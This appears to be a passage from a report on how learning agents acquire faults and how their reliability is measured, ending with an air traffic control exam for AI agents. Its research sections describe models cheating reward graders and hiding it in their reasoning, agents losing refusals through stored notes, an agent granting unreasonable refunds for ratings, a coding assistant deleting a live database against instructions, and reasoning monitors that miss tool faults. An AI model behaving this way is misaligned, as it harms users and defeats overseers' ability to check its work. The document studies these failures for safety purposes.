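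Developers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but some training settings make that reasoning less informative. Golechha and colleagues found that a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, a common way to keep training stable, made models more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

All these experiments are staged to some degree, because the researchers told the models about the cheats or picked tasks they knew to be flawed. Qi and colleagues describe their model as a plausible stand-in for a real training run without Anthropic's usual effort to prevent and detect cheating. Their results are therefore better evidence of what could happen without that effort than of how released models behave.

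### Tasks that fit more than one goal

Even a reward that measures exactly the right thing can produce an agent with the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, which vary so much in difficulty that they form a natural curriculum.

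Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, until it reached the coin reliably. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward in training, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the coin.

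This is called goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In reward hacking, the agent scores well on a faulty reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but it would reveal the fault only on a level where the intended goal and the wrong one require different actions.

The score can still mislead, because an agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coins were placed randomly, the agent collected 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% collected by a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

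Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall that had always been beside the coin. They made the wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, the coin.

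#### How much variety is enough

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at finding it elsewhere, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

Another game required more variety to correct the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner, the agent still used the cheese's usual location as a guide. It stopped only when the region was quite large. A curriculum designer therefore can't assume that a percentage that worked for one task will work for another.

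In a curriculum, the kind of variety matters more than the number of tasks. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in layout and difficulty, but none of them separated the coin from the end of the level. An automatic curriculum that only selects from a fixed set can't add the missing kind of level. It would often select levels with a randomly placed coin if the set included them, because their success variance would be 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

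A related risk of teaching a job in parts is that the agent can start treating a useful step as a goal. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. An arrivals agent trained only on heavy traffic, where nearly every speed change helped, might likewise keep issuing speed changes when there are almost no aircraft.

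Sometimes the designers haven't settled what the goal is. An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That choice was consistent with its training. Designers can add tasks in which the possible goals conflict, but this resolves only the ambiguities they have thought of.

These experiments used small networks in simple games, and the experimenters created the ambiguity themselves, so they knew where to look for it. A language model learns from much more varied material, which should rule out many accidental goals, but nobody can list everything its training tasks have in common.

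### Safeguards that wear away

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Later training in which the model never practises refusing can weaken this behaviour, much as catastrophic forgetting weakens other skills. Notes the agent stores can also weaken it, even though the weights stay the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when an agent improves itself through its own experience and becomes less safe without anyone attacking it.

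In their clearest case, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model worked through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers gave it 160 requests for malicious programs before and after this. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of the requests and fulfilled 0.6%. With the notes, it refused 54.4%, fulfilled 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the other 25%.

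Changing the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model practises on programming problems it writes itself. After this training, a coding model with 7 billion weights refused 0.6% of the same malicious requests, down from 31.3%. The model's weak original safeguards were easily lost, but this doesn't show how well strong safeguards would hold up.

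Erosion can also be sudden. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested an agent after every ten rounds of work. It was stable until round 60, when its behaviour got much worse, so an operator who tested and approved it at round 50 would have had no warning. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the change, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general process: the agent stores whatever earned good feedback, retrieves it for similar jobs and applies it more and more widely.

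#### Why harmless experience does damage

It is not obvious why notes on ordinary work should make an agent less likely to refuse a harmful request. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had seven models store experience from harmless tasks only. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful ones. To check whether longer instructions alone could explain this, the researchers replaced the stored experience with an equal amount of other text. These are the shares of harmful web-browsing tasks that three of the models carried out:

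| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the notes was therefore responsible. Zhao and colleagues explain that a record of successful work shows how to get things done but not when to stop. When they also stored examples of refusing harmful tasks, the agent became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

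*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' gain in ability and loss of safety together. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After ordinary tasks and feedback, they could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

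The agents that had learned completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that hadn't. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did. These results exaggerate the difference in safety, because the search for test tasks favoured ones that the copies handled safely. Across all the candidate tasks in the search, the agents that had learned behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies in 833 (24%). This smaller difference is still statistically significant.

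#### Partial repairs

No remedy has fully restored the lost caution without a drawback. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. They also gave a short round of safety training to one of the models that had changed its weights. Its share of safe answers on a standard test had fallen from 64% to 59.5%, and the training raised it to 62.75%.

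Checking each skill works better, at least against deliberate misuse. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), nine of every 21 tasks were malicious, and agents saved unsafe steps from them inside otherwise useful skills. Those steps then reappeared in harmless tasks. In one agent, checking skills when it wrote them and again when it retrieved them cut the harm in later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. The checks also removed some steps that later work needed. Mao and colleagues did not test the checks on agents that had done only harmless work.

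Another option is to monitor the agent's reasoning before it acts. The monitor that Das and colleagues built caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by altered instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% of those caused by altered tools. The agent's reasoning for using a tool can look harmless even when the fault is inside the tool.

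The evidence for erosion is broader than the evidence for cheating that spreads, since several groups have found erosion in many models. But it comes from simulated requests, with other language models doing most of the judging, and from agents that lacked some of the protections of a commercial product. Zhao and colleagues followed their agents for at most 800 steps and saw no recovery. A working agent might take that many in a few days.

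### Broader training against stronger optimisation

Some of this evidence suggests that broader training will correct these faults. Adding a few varied levels to training largely corrected the CoinRun agent, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked. If wrong goals and bad habits survive because training was too narrow to rule them out, they should become increasingly rare in new models, which are trained on an enormous range of tasks.

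Others expect the faults to get worse as training becomes more powerful. One of the researchers behind *Training a misaligned reward seeker* writes that reward hacking is very hard to remove from large amounts of reinforcement learning and will probably get harder to remove as models get smarter. One reason to expect this is that longer training gives a model more chances to find a flaw in the reward. If each random attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a flaw, a run of 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a run of a million will almost certainly find it. Once the model has exploited the flaw, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. Langosco and colleagues write that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

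The two sides are partly describing different faults. Variety removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the tasks. The coin's position is easy to vary, so always running right soon stops earning the reward. But all 80 environments in Anthropic's experiment, however different, had a grader that the model could fool. Adding more such tasks would have given the model more practice at fooling graders. Broader training should therefore help most with accidental goals, and much less with flaws that all the tasks share.

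The experiments don't yet show how much each factor matters. GPT-OSS 120B learned many ways to cheat without wider misconduct, while Anthropic's larger model also attacked other systems. But the two models differed in size, tasks and amount of training. Greater ability also has no simple effect on erosion. When Shao and colleagues gave top models misleading memories of past successes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled and GPT-5 the least.

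An arrivals agent would probably do all its exercises under a single scoring program, even if the traffic varied. If that program doesn't count delay, training on more traffic will only give the agent more practice at leaving aircraft circling. The developers would do better to vary the judging as well, for instance by having experienced controllers review a sample of the exercises without seeing the scores.

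## Measuring how reliable an agent is

An average success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not on which tasks or with what consequences. Suppose two agents that manage aircraft arrivals each handle 90% of their exercises correctly. One fails whenever a runway closes and at no other time, so a controller can take over during closures and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails on a random 10% of exercises of every kind, so a controller can't predict when to step in. The success rate also counts an unnecessary delay the same as two aircraft landing too close together.

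*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes products that failed in ways an average score would not show. In July 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to change it. A New York City chatbot gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for a general-purpose agent, because people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure and can't list everything users will ask of it. The researchers instead measure four dimensions of behaviour that recur in the standards of safety-critical industries.

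| Dimension | What it means for an agent | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It behaves the same way when it repeats a task | A reactor protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown |
| Robustness | It copes with faults, changed formats and rewording | The US aviation regulator requires sensor tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration |
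| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it is likely to fail | Nuclear analysts model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each one is |
| Safety | Its failures do limited harm | Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |

These divide into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the experimenters run each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores

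(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36. One that succeeds in three out of five scores only 0.04. The formula comes from comparing the variance of the results, p(1 − p), with its maximum of ¼, since 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on ability, so a task the agent always fails scores 1, just like a task it always completes. The score therefore means little without the success rate. It is also too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.20, because five results can't split evenly and are often lopsided.

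The chance of k successes in a row, written pass^k, is a more direct measure for an agent that has to repeat a job. If each attempt succeeds independently 90% of the time, the chance of eight in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For the same agent, the more traditional pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would be 99.999999%. The arrivals agent that fails only during runway closures would pass all eight attempts on 90% of its exercises.

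The other consistency metrics measure whether the agent uses the same mix of actions from run to run, takes them in the same order, and spends similar amounts of time and money. Order can matter even when the result is right. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave the customer paying for something the shop doesn't have.

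### Robustness and predictability

Robustness is the agent's success rate under some disturbance divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers the success rate from 80% to 72%, the agent's robustness is 0.9.

To measure predictability, the experimenters ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The Brier metric combines the two:

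1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents each succeed on eight of ten tasks. Agent A is 80% confident on every task. Agent B is 95% confident on the eight successes and 30% confident on the two failures.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier | 0.84 | 0.98 |

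Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the two failures. With agent B, a controller could catch both by checking only the low-confidence cases.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety metrics measure how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breaches are. Multiplying them gives the risk:

risk = share of tasks with a breach × average severity of the worst breach in those tasks

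A breach of low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but report safety separately, because an average can hide rare, severe failures. For example, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the OpenAI model averaged 0.89 on this simulated customer-service test, with scores of 0.84 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.97 for robustness. It broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a risk of 0.038 and a safety score of 0.96. Including safety would have raised the overall score to 0.90 despite these violations.

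The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that deletes a database in one task out of a hundred has a risk of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, the same as an agent that makes a trivial error in four tasks out of a hundred (0.04 × 0.25). An operator would need to see severe breaches listed separately to tell the two agents apart.

### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models in the first version of their study, published in February 2026, and 15 in a later version for the ICML conference. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from March 2024 to May 2026. They attempted 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.

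Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail. They found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The published estimates of the trends come from the first version. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by causaLens, which sells agent software, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that reliability rose at one-seventh the rate of accuracy on one benchmark and half the rate on the other. Kahn says the larger gap was on τ-bench, but GAIA fits the researchers' own description better.

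That first version also used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. The researchers corrected it after readers noticed the mistake. With the new formula, the 15 models score between 55% and 87% across the two benchmarks in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, instead of the 30% to 75% the team first announced.

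The sevenfold difference also exaggerates the lag, because reliability had less room to improve. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had a reliability of 0.69 out of 1. The most accurate answered 79.2% correctly and had a reliability of 0.84. This was 76% of the possible improvement in accuracy over the first agent and 48% of the possible improvement in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than a factor of seven.

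GPT-5.5 came out about four months after GPT-5.2 and was better in nearly every respect on τ-bench. The GPT-5.2 scores come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| τ-bench result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
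| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor, and neither was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Outcome consistency and discrimination lag most. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Calibration and rule-following have improved noticeably, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common rule violations.

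The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy when the researchers rephrased the questions with typos and abbreviations. Most models scored close to 1 for coping with tool failures, but that test was mild. The test software disrupted a fifth of tool calls, then automatically retried each disrupted call up to three times. Based on the published probabilities, only about 2% of calls still failed after the retries.

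In late November 2026 the tracker still had no results for models released that autumn, so the lag may have changed. The tests also don't cover learning, and Rabanser and colleagues leave the reliability of agents that build up memory over long sessions to future work.

### Objections to the metrics

A consistency score can penalise harmless variety. A coding agent that sometimes writes its tests first and sometimes last may produce equally good programs, but its score for order falls. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that variety can even be the better policy. If one of two actions will work and the agent can't tell which, always choosing the same one may fail every time, whereas choosing at random succeeds half the time on average, whichever action works. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any metric that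 doesn't suit the job. For arrival control, the order of commands may matter little in itself, but a controller working beside the agent needs to anticipate what it will do.

An open review on the site PREreview objects to the equal weights in the overall score and notes that related metrics may count the same strength twice. It also questions the use of a language model to judge harm, since nobody has fully established how well that judge works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem of weights by replacing the overall score with a minimum for each metric, which the examiners set before testing begins. An agent can't then make up for frequent rule-breaking by being consistent.

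A more basic objection is that agents may become reliable just by becoming accurate enough, because an agent that never fails is consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study. But they think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their own results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't believe it, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

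### How many trials a claim needs

Showing that an agent has reached such a level takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An examiner therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. Even then, an airport with 1,000 arrivals a day could still average nearly one failure a day. If one trial fails, the examiner needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

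The agent also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 1,000 cases on average, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, compared with 74% if it fails once in 10,000.

By this standard, common benchmarks are very small. An agent that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks could still fail on 11% of similar ones. Running each task five times produces 130 results, but they aren't independent, because an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again.

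The trials must also resemble the real job. Tests under easy conditions provide almost no evidence about how an agent performs under difficult ones, and a large number of easy cases can hide poor results on hard cases. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting stress-test results separately from those for ordinary cases, each with a confidence interval.

This kind of testing can't practically confirm aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years. A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed would still need more than three years, and the result would be only as good as the simulation. Aviation also relies on software standards that require deterministic behaviour, defined operating conditions and checks during development, but an examiner has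 much less to inspect in a neural network's weights.

Independent safeguards can reduce the amount of testing needed. If an agent and a separate conflict alarm each fail in one hour out of 32,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Confirming the one-in-32,000 rate for each would take about 95,000 hours, or 11 years, of testing without a failure, which simulators could shorten to a practical length. But the second safeguard can't just be another copy of the agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate how often both fail at once.

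### How learning weakens earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same during and after the test. Pan and colleagues write that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. They would treat a learning system as a new version after every update it keeps, like a machine after a repair, and test it again.

How much of the old evidence survives depends on how much the update changed. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where its decision is different. If the old failure rate is at most f, and the update changes the decision in at most a share d of cases, then

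new failure rate ≤ f + d

Suppose 3,000 clean trials have shown that an agent's failure rate, f, is at most 0.1%. After an update, the examiner can show that d, the rate at which the old and new versions decide differently, is also at most 0.1% by running both on 3,000 cases and finding no difference. This is easier than a full test because nobody has to judge which decisions were right, but it takes just as many cases. The bounds also add up, so after ten updates checked this way, the bound on the failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%.

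Comparing an agent's decisions before and after an update only works if the agent is consistent. If it decides a tenth of cases differently each time it repeats them, the new version will differ from the old on at least a tenth of cases, even if the update had no effect. Consistency is therefore valuable in a learning agent even where variety does no harm, because it lets an examiner see what an update changed.

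Where the agent stores what it learns also affects how many tests an examiner has to repeat. A change to the weights can affect any decision, but a new note affects only the cases in which the harness loads it or leaves out something else to make room. In other cases, the model has the same weights and context as before, so the earlier trials still count. An examiner who can identify the affected cases from the harness's records could concentrate the new tests on them. If the note concerns one airline's crews, those cases might be a few per cent of arrivals.

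An agent that writes a note after each of 1,000 landings a day would change too often for anyone to test every version. The operator could collect the notes and release them together after a monthly test, but the agent couldn't use them until then. Or the agent could use new notes immediately while the operator watches its failure rate. Pan and colleagues recommend recording how much the system was used as well as how often it failed, because three failures in 100 hours is a much worse result than three in 100,000. But monitoring detects a rise in failures only after some have happened. The customer-service agent would have had a good record for the 60 rounds before it began granting unreasonable refunds.

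Evidence of an agent's reliability eventually goes out of date even if the agent is frozen, because the traffic, procedures and tools around it change. For instance, if the minimum gap between landings were increased, 3,000 trials without a failure under the old rule would be out of date.

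## Air traffic control: requirements for a learning agent and an exam for it

Air traffic control rules can change from one day to the next, so a machine that can't learn is of limited use. The work is also dangerous, so nobody wants to rely on a machine whose test results are out of date. In 2018, Bieger and Thórisson used air traffic control as a case to work out what a general-purpose learning system would need before controllers could work with it.

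### One task at a time

Bieger and Thórisson want the machine to take on tasks one by one, beside a controller who keeps doing the rest, rather than have one large system take over the whole job at once. Controllers have spent about a century refining their methods, and they aim to prevent every collision, not 99.999% of them. A machine that made fewer errors than people on average might still be unusable, because nobody could be sure that it wouldn't fail unpredictably.

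Air traffic control calls for cumulative learning because the machine has to learn new tasks while controllers already depend on it for the old ones. Otherwise, programmers would have to write software for each task and change it with every new directive.

### Four groups of requirements

The list has 19 requirements in four groups. The first group covers learning from labelled examples, from data without feedback, from rewards and from teaching, which includes demonstrations, explanations, arguments and reading. Even learning by imitation is demanding, because the machine has to recognise what the controller did, work out its own equivalent action, and perhaps infer what the controller was trying to achieve.

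The second group consists of the components of cumulative learning, such as transfer and learning from few examples. Bieger and Thórisson allow a system to pause its learning, preferably as briefly as possible, provided that no designer has to step in while it runs.

Flexibility, the third group, contains the requirements that matter most for working beside a person:

- Modularity means that the user can switch off each learned task separately. A controller might keep the landing-time predictions during a storm but turn off the suggestions for resolving conflicts.
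- Awareness of its own limits means that the system judges the risk of a situation in light of what it can do. When its confidence is low, it must notify a human.
- Adaptation to changed rules means that people can tell the system about a change. If the minimum gap between aircraft goes up, the system should ideally apply the new figure almost at once. Having to retrain one module is a middling result, and having to retrain the whole system is a bad one.

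Robustness to unannounced changes, such as unfamiliar weather, is a separate requirement. The agent must also grow through teaching alone, handle time, and accept inputs of varying size, because the number of aircraft in range keeps changing.

The last group of requirements concerns understandability. People should be able to read what the system has learned, trace how it reached a decision, and verify its functions in pieces small enough for a program to check.

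A system that never stops learning is hard to verify, because any update can put an earlier check out of date. The list of requirements does not include a way for an operator to pause the learning or restore an earlier version, though anyone responsible for the system would want both after a bad update.

### The 2018 table and how it has aged

Bieger and Thórisson graded eight approaches against the list. An approach got a full mark for a requirement if a typical design met it with minimal or no changes, and a half mark if some variation might meet it with effort. Neural networks got a full mark for learning from labelled examples but failed "virtually every" requirement. NARS and AERA, the two systems that reason with explicit beliefs and small causal models, met nearly all of them. No other approach got any mark for lifelong learning, robustness to change, natural growth or handling time.

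Bieger and Thórisson graded the designs without running the systems. They looked for the components that each requirement seemed to need, but a component can be present and still work badly. NARS, for instance, did worse than basic reinforcement learning at driving a simulated taxi. "Minimal changes" also seems inconsistent with their own estimate that a student would need a year to prepare NARS for this project. Thórisson helped to build AERA, so the list of requirements was likely to resemble what AERA's designers had already set out to provide.

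Their complaints about neural networks were fair at the time, but networks have changed a lot since. The table compares their 2018 judgement with two kinds of current agent. One is a language model with a harness, and the other is a reinforcement learner that Carvell, De Ath and colleagues trained to steer simulated aircraft (*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

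| Requirement | Neural networks in 2018 | Language-model agent | Reinforcement learner for aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from teaching | Possible with effort | Yes, from instructions and corrections | No, from rewards only |
| Learns several tasks | Possible with effort | Yes | Separate training for turns and for climbs |
| Learns throughout its working life | No | In its notes, while the weights stay fixed | No |
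| Adapts to a changed rule | No | Often at once, if the rule is in its context | Only by retraining |
| Handles a varying number of aircraft | No | Yes, as text | No, the number is fixed |
| Is legible | No | Its notes are, its weights aren't | No |

The old verdict still fits the reinforcement learner well. Its inputs for avoiding a collision include the distance and direction to the other aircraft, but not the minimum distance it must keep. If the authorities changed that minimum, the learner could not detect the change. Its inputs also form a single list with fixed places for each aircraft, and the list has no place for a third.

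A language-model agent does much better, mostly because of the text and software around the network. Because its modularity lies mostly outside the network, it is less secure than it looks. If an operator deletes the agent's written skill for resolving conflicts, the model may still propose a speed change from its general knowledge. Switching the task off therefore requires the harness to block such commands, and engineers can at least test that block like any other software.

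Adapting to a new rule is similar. The model can apply a new minimum gap as soon as it reads the rule, but someone also has to find every saved script that still contains the old gap.

Awareness of limits remains the weakest of the three. In the airline tests of agent reliability, most models' stated confidence did little to separate failures from successes, so an agent that called for help only when its confidence was low would often have failed without calling. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, a paper on a simulated UK airspace, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) suggest a check that doesn't rely on the agent's confidence. Engineers define the range of conditions that their data cover, and the simulation alerts the agent when live traffic or weather falls outside it. The agent could then hand control back to a person. This would catch unfamiliar situations but not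 mistakes in familiar ones.

### An exam written for human trainees

A list of requirements can guide the choice of a design, but it can't show that the finished agent controls traffic well. Project Bluebird tests this directly. It is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team turned the first course for NATS trainees into an exam for machines, called Machine Basic Training.

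The human course lasts five months and follows requirements set by the UK's aviation regulator. Trainees study in a classroom and control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises set in Medway, a fictional sector of airspace. Most of the aircraft are en route between airports. Trainees must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and deliver each one to the next sector at an agreed point and height.

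The team adapted the course in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. Instructors mark human trainees in six areas. Machine Basic Training covers four of these (safety, controlling, planning and coordination) and leaves out communication and human factors. The agents send their commands through software instead of speaking on the radio. The agreed exit heights are fixed in advance, and the examiners can switch off the wind. An agent that passed would therefore have done less than a human trainee who passed, and even the trainee would have to complete advanced training before controlling real aircraft.

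Agents can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises are hidden. The exam itself has several steps:

1. The agent controls three exercises of 30 minutes each while an instructor watches.
2. The instructor writes a report on each exercise and grades each area on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".
3. A separate, certified assessor reads all the reports and looks for patterns. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated one may.
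4. The assessor marks each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, the candidate must be satisfactory in all of them.

#### Whether the instructors agree

An exam that relies on instructors' judgement is useful only if they judge alike. To check this, the team replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each one independently.

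The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59. This measures how similarly two people rank the same runs, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The second figure adds little to the first, because for m raters who mark the same runs

mean Spearman = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors and W = 0.64, this gives 0.58.

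Agreement between instructors was far better than chance, which the team confirmed by shuffling the scores many times. At 0.59 it is moderate, though Carvell and colleagues call it strong. One instructor's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's, so a borderline candidate's result could depend on which instructor was watching. Having a second person review three written reports should reduce that risk. The instructors were also about as consistent when scoring machines as when scoring people, which matters because an agent may solve a problem in a way that no trainee would.

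#### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents have taken the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments. Some rules keep aircraft safe and resolve conflicts, while others shorten routes and get aircraft up to cruising height sooner. Falcon, which has no such rules, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights. It makes many small random changes to the plans and keeps moving towards the versions that score best for safety and efficiency.

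These are the assessor's final grades from 2025:

| Area | What examiners look for | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart, and would do so without further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate turns and well-timed climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
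| Planning | Plans that allow for traffic still to come | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit. Its routes looked less like the techniques instructors teach, and it scored lower than Hawk on controlling in the individual exercises. Computing power was also a problem in January. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam, and that it then struggled with long-term planning. He attributed this to processing speed, not the agent's method, but controllers still need plans in time to use them.

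The written reports helped Hawk's developers more than the grades did. In January, three aircraft missed their exit heights, one by so much that it affected two other sectors, and the assessor found that Hawk's plans didn't always consider the wider situation. The developers changed Hawk's rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

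The developers did the learning that produced this improvement. Hawk kept nothing from its practice or its first exam, and Falcon plans by searching, not from experience. Neither is a cumulative learner, so their grades are evidence about the exam and about two conventional methods of automation. The second exam may also have been less of a surprise than the first. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the second exam probably repeated the same ones after Hawk's developers had read detailed reports on them.

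### Failing on safety without losing separation

Hawk failed on safety in August, although it never let two aircraft get too close. The assessor recorded one unsafe instruction, which Hawk corrected with new headings, and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon had failed for the same reason in January, also without letting any aircraft get too close.

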